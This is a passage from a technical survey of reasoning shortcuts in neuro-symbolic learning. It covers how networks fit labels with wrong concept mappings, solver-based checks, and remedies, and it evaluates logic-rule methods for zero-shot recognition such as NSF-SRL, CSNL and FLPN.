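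A network that always answers 0 scores 980/5,139, or 19.1 per cent, the same score as Logic Tensor Networks. Always answering 0 isn't a shortcut, because it gets three of the four training sums wrong. The scores below 1 per cent can't come from shortcuts either, because any network that classifies each image separately and gets all four sums right must recognise the zeros and ones. The digit counts suggest that these systems never learned the sums, although Takemura and Inoue describe them as struggling to escape shortcuts.

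Once the data include 0+2=2, only one mapping fits, so any remaining failure comes from the optimisation or the set-up. NeurASP reached 97.4 per cent with one notation for the rules and 41.1 per cent with another. The four-sum results are also puzzling, because the example rules that Takemura and Inoue print would exclude both shortcuts from the start. Those rules allow only the pair 2 and 3 for a sum of 5, and only 2 and 4 for a sum of 6. The three mappings exist only if the rules allow every pair with the right sum.

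In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) trained similar systems on the same four sums, but for 60 passes through the data instead of five. Their versions of DeepProbLog and of a system based on semantic loss are much clearer cases of shortcuts, because both predicted every sum correctly while their average F1 score for the digits was below 0.28.

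### Where shortcuts come from

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, give a formal definition. Let c be the true values of all the concepts in an input, and let β be the rules that turn concept values into a label. A function α, which replaces true concept values with others, fits the training data if:

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c that occurs in training

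If α changes any concept values, it is a reasoning shortcut. The definition assumes that the input fully determines the concepts and that the concepts fully determine the label.

Counting shortcuts means counting the functions that pass this test, and the count depends on whether the network sees both digits at once or classifies each image separately. A network that sees both can assign each training pair any two digits with the right sum. With digits from 0 to 4, one ordered pair sums to 0, two sum to 1, four sum to 5 and three sum to 6, so 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 mappings pass. Only three pass for a network that classifies each image separately. Adding 0+2=2 to the training set reduces the three mappings to one but increases the 24 to 72, because the network that sees both digits can label the new pair in any of three ways, independently of the others.

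Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors, and all of them appear in this example:

- The rules allow several digit pairs for the same sum.
- The training data omit the sums that would separate those pairs.
- The network may be flexible enough to use different meanings in different contexts.
- The loss rewards only the total probability of the correct label, so it is equally low for every mapping that fits.

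A network can also combine several mappings by giving each some probability. According to a result that van Krieken and colleagues cite, every concept predictor that gets all the labels right is a mixture of mappings that pass the test. So if only the intended mapping passes, perfect label accuracy guarantees correct concepts on the kinds of input that training covers.

### Independent concepts and false confidence

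When several mappings fit, a good predictor's output would reflect that uncertainty. Most neuro-symbolic systems can't represent it because they model the concepts as independent given the input.

Van Krieken and colleagues demonstrate the problem with pairs of digits, each 0 or 1, labelled only by whether the two differ. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 leaves every label unchanged. They trained an independent model 20 times. It learned the labels every time, but in 11 runs it classified every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, with high confidence.

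Suppose the images show 0 and 1. A model that is suitably uncertain about which digit is which would give probability 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). If the model instead treats the digits as independent, and each has probability 0.5 of being a 1, it must give 0.25 to every pair, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). The probability that the digits differ then falls to 0.5. An independent model can predict the label confidently only by giving one of the two readings a high probability.

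A model that treats concepts as independent given the input can almost never represent uncertainty between mappings. It provably can only if, for each input, some concepts are fixed and the others can take any combination of values. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* adds that the loss usually has many disconnected minima, so a network that has settled on one mapping can't move gradually to another.

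A more flexible model also needs the right loss. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a network with one output for each of the four digit pairs and measured its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The error was 45 percentage points with the ordinary loss and 7 with a loss that favours equal probabilities for all pairs consistent with the label. Label accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent.

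That loss reduces accuracy when the task has no shortcuts. Van Krieken and colleagues tested this with a different label, which is false only when both digits are 1. A network can learn to recognise the ones from the pairs labelled false, and then the zeros from the other pairs. The independent model recognised 99.9 per cent of digits, while the flexible network with the new loss recognised 75.7 per cent. Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires had used this task to argue that independence isn't a problem. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that a task without shortcuts can't settle the question.

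### Checking a rule set before training

A developer can look for shortcuts before training any network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search as a constraint problem. Each network output is an unknown, the concept names are its possible values, and each training sum is a constraint. A solver first confirms that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and searches for another that does. If no other exists, the rules and data allow only the intended mapping.

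Simpler checks can miss shortcuts. For example, one check swaps two concept names and tests whether every constraint still holds. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but shifting all three to (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1) breaks none, so the check misses both shortcuts.

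The full check is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method is known that is efficient on every problem. In practice, each search below took about half a second or less, though the solver stopped after 10,000 mappings. The last column counts only shortcuts that give every output a different concept name:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with no repeated name |
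|---|---|---|---|
| Do two digits differ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR, rendered objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky, coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA, driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA, simulated driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

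The last four rows use only two to eight invented examples per task. A full training set could rule out many of these mappings, so the large counts don't measure how ambiguous the real benchmarks are. A count of zero would stay zero with more data, because extra examples can only remove mappings.

When the check finds a shortcut, a repair program picks one output on which the shortcut and the intended mapping differ, fixes that output's meaning, and searches again. Fixing one output was enough for MNIST-Half. BDD-OIA required fixing all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The program failed on SDD-OIA even after 100 rounds, which is odd because fixing all 21 outputs leaves only the intended mapping by definition.

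### Shortcuts that differ only in their names

Takemura and colleagues also ask whether the alternatives are relabellings of one another, which affects how much work a repair takes. In the example with three shifted names, fixing one output determines the other two. They define a relabelling as one permutation of a single list of values, applied to every output.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this definition doesn't fit benchmarks whose concepts have different kinds of values. CLE4EVR shows two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. Its rule requires the objects to match in colour, shape and material. Leaving out size, 12 of the 144 possible descriptions satisfy the rule, which makes 66 pairs of solutions. Xu calculated how many of these pairs no permitted relabelling can connect:

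| Permitted relabelling | Relabellings that preserve the rule | Pairs left unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything, with each list padded to three values | 2 | 90.91% |
| One for each kind of attribute | 24 | 0% |
| One for each attribute of each object | 24 | 0% |

Padding treats a colour, a shape and a material as the same value if they have the same position in the configuration file. Reordering the shapes in that file changes which of them the relabelling swaps, although the rule stays the same. The 90.91 per cent therefore comes from the encoding. The corrected figure of 0 per cent means that all 12 solutions are relabellings of one another, not that CLE4EVR has no shortcuts.

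Even after the correction, the result depends on which relabellings are allowed. With the unconstrained sizes included, allowing one relabelling for each kind of attribute leaves 44.86 per cent of pairs unconnected, while allowing one for each attribute of each object leaves none. A network that processes both objects in the same way can produce only the first type. Xu doesn't dispute the earlier shortcut counts under their own encoding, but notes that the public configuration isn't enough to reconstruct that encoding.

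Xu's experiments with trained networks also show that a possible shortcut may never occur. Ten training runs for each of several digit-arithmetic tasks produced 94 cases where the network misread the digits but got the right answer. In all of them, the answer was a product of zero, so misreading the other digit did not change it. Twelve other answers also allowed alternatives that the network could have learned, but none appeared. Independent misreadings alone would have produced about 6.2 cases with wrong digits and a right answer per run, compared with the 9.4 observed, so many of the 94 were probably ordinary errors hidden by multiplication by zero.

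### Label accuracy beside concept accuracy

Song and Hoehndorf measured both kinds of accuracy on four tasks. They compared training on the final labels alone, adding soft rules about the concepts, and adding a human label for every concept. The concept score is the average F1 over all concepts:

| Task | Label accuracy, all three methods | Concept F1, final labels only | With soft rules | With concept labels |
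|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 76.6–77.0% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Logic on three binary digits | 99.99% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Digit addition | 98.5–98.9% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| MNIST-Half | 100% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Within each row, label accuracy hardly varies, but the concept score can more than quadruple. Someone who chose a model by its label accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing about its concepts.

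The digit addition result is surprising, because systems in Takemura and Inoue's tests learned to recognise about 90 per cent of digits from ordinary sums. The design of Song and Hoehndorf's network probably explains the difference. It has separate outputs for the left and right digits, and swapping them leaves every sum unchanged. Takemura and Inoue applied the same classifier to each image, which prevents the swap.

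The soft rules work like those in a Markov logic network, with weights fixed in advance. For digit addition, the rule that mattered was about the order of the two digits, which the researchers had controlled when they built the dataset. Removing this rule lowered the concept score from 0.50 to 0.26 but lowered label accuracy by only 0.2 points. The other rules helped little because they still allowed the left and right digits to be swapped.

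A soft rule also loses its influence as the network's predictions approach certainty. The training loss compares the weighted probability of worlds with the correct label to the weighted probability of all worlds. If the network puts all its probability on one world with the correct label, these two quantities are equal and the loss is zero, even if that world breaks every soft rule. Soft rules can therefore steer a network away from a shortcut early in training, but they can't correct a shortcut once the network gives it all the probability.

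Wrong rules can be harmful too. When Song and Hoehndorf deleted soft rules at random, concept scores fell gradually. When they added a rule that favoured a particular shortcut, predictions moved towards that shortcut as the rule's weight increased.

### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies differ in what they cost and in which shortcuts they address:

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on concepts |
|---|---|---|
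| Label every concept | Annotation of the whole training set | F1 of 0.99 on digit addition, up from 0.21 |
| Label one image per concept | One annotation per concept | Digit accuracy up from 27% to 96% on even-odd sums, and from 32% to 99% on sudoku |
| Add tasks or sums | New labels, and sometimes new rules | NeurASP up from 41% to 97% on MNIST-Half with one more sum, in its better notation |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | An extra network | Should exclude shortcuts that merge concepts, but not swaps |
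| Train an ensemble of three networks | Three times the parameters | Little or no gain in F1, but usually better calibration |

Van Krieken and colleagues call concept labels the most reliable remedy, and a developer may need only a few. If the solver has listed the remaining mappings, the best image to label is one to which they assign different concepts. On MNIST-Half, labelling the digit 2, 3 or 4 identifies the right mapping. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, two well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right mapping among eight. These counts assume that the network applies what it learns from a label to every image of that concept.

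The results for one image per concept come from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026). The network turns each image into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for the labelled examples and slightly altered copies of them. If two digits add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and training favours the pairs whose examples most resemble the two images. The baseline searched the same possible pairs without labelled examples. This is the most impressive remedy for the amount of labelling it needs, but the tests used handwritten digits and simple geometric shapes, and one photograph of a pedestrian is a much poorer guide to other pedestrians than one such image is to others of its kind.

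A new task helps if it treats the confused concepts differently. If a car confuses pedestrians with red lights, also training it on emergencies would expose the confusion, because in an emergency it may drive through a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The extra sum in MNIST-Half also separates confused concepts, though Logic Tensor Networks didn't improve at all with it. Removing a shortcut from the set of possible solutions doesn't ensure that training finds the correct solution.

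Reconstruction requires the system to rebuild the input from its concepts. The 3-2-3 shortcut gives 2 and 4 the same name, and the 4-1-2 shortcut does the same to 1 and 3, so neither keeps enough information to redraw the digit. Swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, so reconstruction can't detect it. The last column of the solver's results therefore shows which shortcuts would remain on each task with reconstruction.

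The system also has to rebuild the image from the concepts themselves. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a system that finds objects in an image and redraws them from richer internal descriptions, which can retain a digit's appearance even if the system names the digit incorrectly. The researchers acknowledge that task labels don't always identify the concepts people have in mind.

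Ensembles are useful when nobody can remove the ambiguity. BEARS, a 2024 method, trains several networks and pushes their concept predictions apart. If some networks learn 0 and 1 correctly and others swap them, their average prediction is uncertain about each digit but still right about whether two digits differ. In Song and Hoehndorf's tests, going from one network to three reduced the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.18 on BDD-OIA and from 0.23 to 0.12 on MNIST-Half, but increased it slightly on the logic task. The concept score fell on two of the four tasks and rose by less than 0.03 on the others, so ensembles are more useful for flagging doubtful concepts than for correcting them.

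### When the weights are learned too

Nearly all of this theory assumes fixed rules. Learning the rule weights together with the network can create new shortcuts, because a change in a weight can compensate for a change in a concept.

Suppose "striped animals are tigers" has weight 1.5 and "tawny animals are tigers" has weight 0.5, and no other evidence bears on the label. An animal that is only striped is a tiger with probability 0.82, and one that is only tawny with probability 0.62. If the network swaps its "striped" and "tawny" outputs, these probabilities swap too. When the weights are fixed, training on enough labelled animals would penalise the swap, which helps keep each output matched to its name. If training can also swap the weights, the original probabilities return and the mistake can no longer be detected from the labels.

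A reader would then see a strong rule about tawny animals and a weak one about striped animals, and both names would be misleading. The weights would accurately describe how the network uses its outputs, but a reader who trusted the names would draw the wrong conclusions about tigers.

The closest theoretical work is *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), which studies models that learn both their concepts and the step from concepts to labels. As Takemura and colleagues summarise it, removing every joint shortcut that uses a single fixed mapping also removes all mixtures of those shortcuts, and the intended solution can then be identified from the data. How often joint shortcuts arise when the learned part is a set of Markov logic weights appears to be unstudied. Song and Hoehndorf keep their weights fixed and leave learning each rule's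 reliability to future work. A direct test would be to train the same network with fixed and with learned weights, then compare its concepts with human labels in each case.

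## Testing rules on classes absent from training

A mismatch between a learned concept and its name can go unnoticed when the test images resemble the training images. A rule for a new class is a harder test because it uses the concepts in a combination that the training labels didn't cover. Several systems do well on such tests, but they also use attribute tables, pre-trained networks and other aids, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that the rules caused the success.

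### From leopards and zebras to tigers

Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two training classes, each with its own rule:

catlike(x) ∧ tawny(x) ∧ spotted(x) ⇒ leopard(x)

horselike(x) ∧ black-and-white(x) ∧ striped(x) ⇒ zebra(x)

NSF-SRL learns to detect these six properties while it learns the two classes. A person then adds the tiger rule without changing any of the network's parameters. The rule takes "catlike" and "tawny" from the leopards and "striped" from the zebras. For a new photograph, the concept network scores each property in the rule, and fuzzy logic combines these scores into one for "tiger".

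Two classes would be too few in practice. Every catlike animal in this training set is also tawny and spotted, so a network could use one leopard detector for all three properties and still fit both rules and every label. Adding lions, which are catlike and tawny but not spotted, would help separate the properties. The actual experiment used 40 animal classes for training.

The new rule also has no learned weight, because training sets a weight from labelled images and there are none of tigers. Yu and colleagues describe no weight for new rules and leave the decision to fuzzy logic, which can favour one rule over another. Suppose a second new rule makes anything catlike and short-tailed a bobcat, and image 7 scores 0.6 for "short-tailed":

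| Logic | Tiger conditions (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | Bobcat conditions (0.9, 0.6) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.504 | 0.54 | Bobcat |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | 0.50 | Bobcat |
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.60 | Tiger |

For a class absent from training, the penalty for longer rules changes the label, while for a familiar class it affects only which explanation the system shows. Rules from an attribute table can be much longer than these, and in Łukasiewicz logic a long rule can score 0 even when the network scores every attribute highly. A weight could compensate for length, but someone would have to choose it without examples or borrow it from the rules for similar animals.

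### New classes, new combinations and mixed tests

Zero-shot learning means identifying classes that were absent from training. In its ordinary form, every test image shows an unseen class, and the system can choose only among unseen classes. With ten such classes, random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

In another version, only the combination of parts is new. The training data may include people riding horses and people standing beside elephants, and the network must then recognise a person riding an elephant.

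Generalised zero-shot learning mixes images of seen and unseen classes and allows any class as the answer. This is much harder than choosing among unseen classes alone, because networks favour the classes they trained on. Martone, Manigrasso and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOtypical Logic Tensor Networks (PROTO-LTN) for Zero Shot Learning*, give results for DEM, a 2017 system without logic rules that matches images to lists of class attributes. They cover AWA2, a collection of 50 animal classes, ten of them unseen. DEM's accuracy on unseen animals was 67.1 per cent when it chose among those ten. When it chose among all 50, its accuracy was 30.5 per cent on unseen animals and 86.4 per cent on seen ones.

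The usual summary of such a test is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

harmonic mean = 2 × unseen × seen / (unseen + seen)

For DEM, the harmonic mean is 2 × 30.5 × 86.4 / 116.9, or 45.1. The ordinary average would be 58.5, which would obscure how badly DEM does on unseen classes. A system that never recognises an unseen class has a harmonic mean of 0, however well it does on the others.

### NSF-SRL's results

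Yu and colleagues tested NSF-SRL on AWA2 and on CUB, which has 200 bird classes, 50 of them unseen in training. Their charts, which don't include exact figures, show that it was more accurate than nine earlier systems on AWA2 and seven on CUB. All the test images showed unseen classes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the system would mistake a new class for a familiar one. A test that mixed familiar and unseen classes would also require a way to compare two kinds of score, because NSF-SRL gets familiar labels from its task network and new ones from rules.

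For relationships between objects, they measured recall, the share of annotated relationships that appear among a system's top 50 or top 100 predictions for an image:

| System | Recall at 50 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-SRL | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| GPS-Net | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| UVTransE | 27.4 | 34.6 |
| LS-VRU | 27.0 | 32.6 |

LS-VRU is the most useful baseline, because Yu and colleagues based the neural part of NSF-SRL on its architecture. NSF-SRL's gain of 2.4 points over LS-VRU at 50 is modest but plausible evidence that the added module helps. The result depends partly on the scoring, since UVTransE led NSF-SRL at 100, 29.7 to 29.4, when each pair of objects could have only one predicted relation.

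This test includes both combinations seen in training and new ones. On the 1,877 relationships that never occur in training, NSF-SRL again had higher recall than LS-VRU, though Yu and colleagues also plot this result without giving numbers. They don't say whether they excluded the test images when building their rules from annotations, which matters most for this result.

NSF-SRL was also trained on sums of two single digits and tested on longer numbers. It was more accurate than a standard image network trained directly on the longer sums. Rules have a clear advantage here because arithmetic is exact and the digits are the same in both tasks. The rules handle the carrying, so only misread digits can cause errors. If a network reads 98 per cent of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it reads both numbers correctly in 92 per cent of two-digit sums and 85 per cent of four-digit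 sums. Success on this task is weak evidence that a network can recognise tigers using stripes learned from zebras, because the two animals' stripes differ in colour and shape.

For the ablations (tests that remove parts of a system to see what they contribute), Yu and colleagues changed the coefficients of the three terms in the training objective:

| Version | Label term | Rule term | Concept term |
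|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No symbolic module | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker neural module | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| No concept term | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the symbolic module lowered accuracy on both unseen classes and digit sums, and on the sums it lowered accuracy more than halving the label term did. But removing the module sets both the rule and concept terms to 0, and according to the published formulas, the concept network learns only from those two terms. This version therefore loses the rules and also leaves the concept network with no training signal. Yu and colleagues don't explain how it then recognises an unseen class. Setting only the rule term to 0 and keeping the other two at 1 would have tested the rules much more directly, because the concept network could still have learned its concepts.

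### Constraints on unseen relationships

The comparison that Donadello and Serafini made between Logic Tensor Networks with and without constraints is cleaner, and it used the same 1,877 unseen relationships. They trained each version ten times. These are the average recall figures for their best design:

| Task | Top predictions | No constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the relation, with the objects already located | 100 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
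| | 50 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Locate both objects and name the relation | 100 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| | 50 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

The improvement is statistically significant in every row except the third, where recall fell slightly. The constraints rule out relations that make no sense for a given object, which moves the correct relation up the list, but they can't help if the system hasn't found the objects.

Adding measurements of the objects' relative positions and replacing the minimum with the harmonic mean raised the score of the version without constraints from 68.1 to 74.7 on the first task, more than twice the gain from the constraints.

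The large lead over some earlier systems is misleading. Several of them score below 25 on the first task, with identical recall at 50 and 100. This suggests that they proposed only one relation for each pair of objects, whereas Donadello and Serafini ranked all 70 relations. The comparison between their own two versions avoids this problem and is good evidence that true constraints can help with new combinations, by a few points at most.

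### Group rules in CSNL

*Zero-Shot Learning with Knowledge Enhanced Visual Semantic Embeddings* (Sikka, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses rules to guide a network's predictions for classes absent from its training data. The baseline represents class names by word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from text, and assigns each image the class whose embedding fits best. The paper's method, CSNL, adds training losses for rules about attributes and broader groups, such as "if an image shows a carnivore, its class is one of the carnivore classes". The groups include classes absent from training, so the rules affect the scores for those classes before the network is trained on any labelled examples of them.

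The wording of the rules made a large difference, even among rules that zoologists would accept. In a version that also trained on the unlabelled test images, group rules raised the harmonic mean on AWA2 from 42.2 to 64.0, while rules about one class at a time, such as "every tiger is a carnivore", left it at 42.2.

Without the unlabelled test images, CSNL almost never recognised an unseen class in the mixed test, and its harmonic mean on AWA2 was 0.0. When it had to choose only among unseen classes, its accuracy still rose from 47.3 to 61.0 per cent. On the bird dataset, the unlabelled images improved the mixed-test result but lowered accuracy among unseen classes from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. Rules can therefore improve results in one kind of zero-shot test without improving them in the other.

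CSNL applies a rule only when the network is confident about one side of it, and relaxes this requirement as training continues. When CSNL relaxed it too far, the network learned to satisfy the rules without fitting the data. For example, it labelled every image "tiger" and "carnivore", which satisfies the rule about carnivores but is wrong for nearly every animal.

### From PROTO-LTN to FLPN

A group at the Polytechnic University of Turin has developed three systems based on Logic Tensor Networks. PROTO-LTN, from 2022, represents each class by a prototype, a point computed from the class's attributes. The degree of truth of "this image shows a zebra" falls as the image gets farther from the zebra prototype. Martone and colleagues included no background rules, and they show that without them their loss equals DEM's, apart from a constant factor, so writing a task in logic doesn't by itself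 add knowledge. The two systems also performed similarly, with harmonic means of 46.2 and 45.1 on AWA2 and 30.0 and 29.2 on CUB.

*Fuzzy Logic Visual Network (FLVN)* (Manigrasso, Morra and Lamberti, 2023) added rules about broader groups, exceptions and similar images, and did much better than PROTO-LTN. The harmonic mean rose to 73.1 on AWA2 and 71.5 on CUB. But FLVN also retrained the whole image network, which PROTO-LTN had kept fixed, and subtracted a constant from the score of every seen class at test time.

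The subtraction may account for much of the improvement on AWA2:

| System | Unseen accuracy, unseen answers only | Unseen accuracy, any answer |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO-LTN | 67.6% | 32.0% |
| FLVN | 69.8% | 65.8% |

FLVN is only slightly better at telling the ten unseen animals apart. Most of its gain comes from misclassifying fewer of them as seen animals, which is the expected effect of lowering the scores for seen classes. On CUB, accuracy among unseen classes rose from 48.8 to 71.2 per cent, but APN, which has no logic rules, had already reached 72.0. Manigrasso and colleagues left a full ablation of FLVN to later work.

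They provided one in November 2026 with FLPN, the third system. Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026), in *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, start from a version that learns only from labels and add these rules in turn:

- Exceptions: every training class has an image that still fits it when 15 of its less typical attributes are left out.
- Attributes: an image has the attributes of its class that the network finds likely to be visible in it.
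- Groups: every zebra is an ungulate, and so on.
- Similarity: images that look alike have the same class, and images that look very different don't.

They tested two backbones, the networks that first process the image: ResNet-101, which dates from 2015, and a more recent vision transformer, or ViT. Each cell gives accuracy on unseen classes and then on seen ones, in per cent, in the mixed test:

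| Rules | AWA2, ResNet | AWA2, ViT | CUB, ResNet | CUB, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.2 / 82.5 | 72.3 / 86.2 | 67.9 / 72.2 | 65.3 / 76.2 |
| + exceptions | 62.2 / 84.7 | 78.9 / 89.6 | 70.0 / 81.0 | 66.5 / 78.3 |
| + attributes | 66.4 / 80.2 | 80.3 / 89.2 | 70.1 / 80.3 | 72.4 / 73.5 |
| + groups | 67.7 / 79.3 | 82.6 / 85.2 | 71.6 / 80.6 | 71.4 / 74.3 |
| + similarity | 71.0 / 78.4 | 82.4 / 87.6 | 71.7 / 78.9 | 73.7 / 75.3 |

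Together, the rules raised accuracy on unseen classes in all four settings, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Single rules were less reliable. The group rule lowered unseen accuracy by 1.0 point on CUB with the transformer, and it lowered seen accuracy by 4.0 points on AWA2. The attribute rule raised unseen accuracy by 4.2 points on AWA2 with ResNet but lowered seen accuracy by 4.5 points.

The group rule is the only one that adds facts about animals beyond the attribute table, and it changed accuracy on unseen classes by between −1.0 and +2.3 points. The exception and similarity rules are closer to general training techniques. The exception rules leave out attributes at random, which keeps the network from relying on any one of them. Manigrasso and colleagues describe the similarity rules as a form of contrastive learning, a common way to train networks without logic. The rules that a zoologist could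 check therefore contributed little of the total gain.

Two of the four steps changed the architecture as well as the rules. The attribute step added the part of the network that locates attributes in the image, and the group step added its own prototypes. The exception and similarity steps left the architecture unchanged, so their gains are better evidence that the added training losses helped. Small differences may still be due to chance, since the complete system with ViT has a harmonic mean of 84.9 on AWA2 in this ablation but an average of 81.9 over three runs in the main results.

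Against systems without logic rules, FLPN has no consistent lead. These harmonic means follow from the average accuracies in the main results (SUN is a collection of scenes):

| System | Backbone | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLPN | ResNet | 75.8 | 74.6 | 44.8 |
| CSDR, no logic rules | ResNet | 74.6 | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| FLPN | ViT | 81.9 | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| CoAR-ZSL, no logic rules | ViT | 81.9 | 74.4 | 60.9 |

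Manigrasso and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on AWA2 and SUN based on FLPN's best scores, most of which equal its average plus one standard deviation. FLPN's averages are fairer to compare with the single figures they give for other systems.

### What else could explain the gains

Rules about attributes contain new information as well as logic. CSNL's baseline knows only the class names, so when attribute rules improve it, the improvement could come from the attributes alone. Results for DEM help to separate the two, because Sikka and colleagues ran it with class names, while Martone and colleagues give its results with attributes. The figures are accuracy among unseen classes:

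| System | What it knows about each class | AWA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSNL's baseline | Name | 47.3% | 15.9% |
| CSNL | Name, with attributes and groups as rules | 61.0% | 32.5% |
| DEM | Name | 59.9% | 19.6% |
| DEM | Attributes as numbers, no rules | 67.1% | 51.7% |

On both datasets, DEM was more accurate with plain attributes than CSNL was with the same attributes in rules. This is strong evidence that much of the benefit of attribute rules can come from the attributes themselves. The systems differ in other ways, however, which makes the comparison an imperfect test of logic. For example, CSNL treats each attribute as either present or absent, while DEM uses its degree. A bird whose wings look brown in 70 per cent of its photographs counts as not having brown wings in CSNL's rules.

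A class absent from training may still have appeared in pre-training. Most of these systems start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues used 30,337 training and 6,985 test images from AWA2. These counts match an older division of the dataset, in which six of the ten test animals, including the leopard and the giant panda, are also standard ImageNet classes. If their network was pre-trained on ImageNet, as is usual, it had already been trained on labelled examples of most of the test classes. Martone and colleagues used a newer division designed to avoid this overlap.

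Sikka and colleagues chose their unseen classes more carefully for video. Their network had learned from Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions, so they picked 18 actions from a later version that weren't in the original. CSNL's rules raised accuracy on these actions from 42.8 to 50.2 per cent. The rules can therefore help even when labelled pre-training hasn't covered the classes.

The choice of backbone can matter more than the rules. On AWA2, FLPN recognised 72.3 per cent of unseen animals with the transformer and no added rules, and 71.0 per cent with ResNet and all the added rules. CoAR-ZSL's harmonic mean rose by nearly 9 points when it switched to a transformer. Comparing a new system with rules to an older one without them therefore does not show how much the rules help unless both use the same backbone.

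### The missing controls

None of these six studies shuffles the rules to test whether their content matters. For FLPN, a developer could assign the 50 animals of AWA2 to random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, so that a zebra might share a group with a dolphin and a bat, and then retrain the network. If random groups helped as much as real ones, the gain would have come from the extra training loss rather than from the zoological knowledge in the rules.

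The shuffle has to affect only the training rules. Swapping the descriptions of the unseen classes at test time would ruin the accuracy of any system that uses them, with or without logic, because the descriptions are its only information about those classes.

A second control would give a system the same attributes, backbone and training time, but no logic. Comparing PROTO-LTN with DEM comes close to this, and their results are nearly the same. For NSF-SRL, the control could keep the trained concept network and assign each image to the class whose row in the attribute table best matches the concept scores. If this did as well as the tiger rule, the rule would still be a readable description of the class, but the logic wouldn't explain the accuracy.

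The studies also don't report how often predictions for unseen classes satisfy the rules, so none of them tests whether satisfying the rules more often goes with higher accuracy on those classes. The CSNL network that labeled everything a tiger is a reason not to assume this. The question hardly applies to NSF-SRL, because every new label, right or wrong, follows from a rule. To measure the relationship in FLPN, a developer could train many versions with different random starting points and rule strengths, then compare their rule violations and accuracy on the same unseen images.

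### Recognising classes from their names

Vision-language models can also recognise a class without a labelled training set for it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with text from 400 million captioned pictures. Given a photograph and a list of names, it chooses the name that fits best, so a user can add "tiger" without writing a rule. Current general-purpose AI models can also name animals in photographs. None of the six studies, including the FLPN study from November 2026, compares its system with a model of this kind, so their results give no reason to prefer rules to these models for recognising ordinary animals.

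A direct comparison on AWA2 would also be hard to interpret. A vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of captions has almost certainly seen pictures of tigers labeled "tiger", so the class isn't unseen for that model. A fairer test would use classes that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as computer-generated animals with invented names. A rule could still describe such an animal, but the model couldn't recognize it from its name alone. The model should therefore receive the same description in words, such as "a catlike, tawny animal with stripes", so that both systems have the same information.

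## What can be guaranteed or proved about the rules

A system that does well on test images, whether of familiar or unseen classes, may still violate its rules on the next image. A developer can guarantee compliance by building the rules into the output, and can sometimes prove that a rule holds for a whole range of inputs. Either guarantee covers only the rules as written and the concepts as the network detects them.

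### What a soft rule leaves open

Suppose an image certainly meets the tiger rule's conditions and no other evidence bears on the label. A rule of weight w then leaves a probability of 1/(1 + e^w) that the animal is not a tiger. For a weight of 1.5, this is 18 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent requires a weight of about 6.9, and even then the probability of at least one violation among 1,000 such animals is 63 per cent.

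Contrary evidence from the network can outweigh either weight:

| Network's own probability of tiger | Probability of violation, weight 1.5 | Weight 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 50% |

Most systems output the more probable label. With a weight of 1.5, such a system breaks the rule whenever the network alone gives "tiger" a probability below 0.18. With a weight of 6.9, the threshold is 0.001, and an overconfident network can easily fall below it. Being able to break the rule is useful for the ginger tabby, but a rule about red lights may need to hold every time.

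### Repairing a forbidden output

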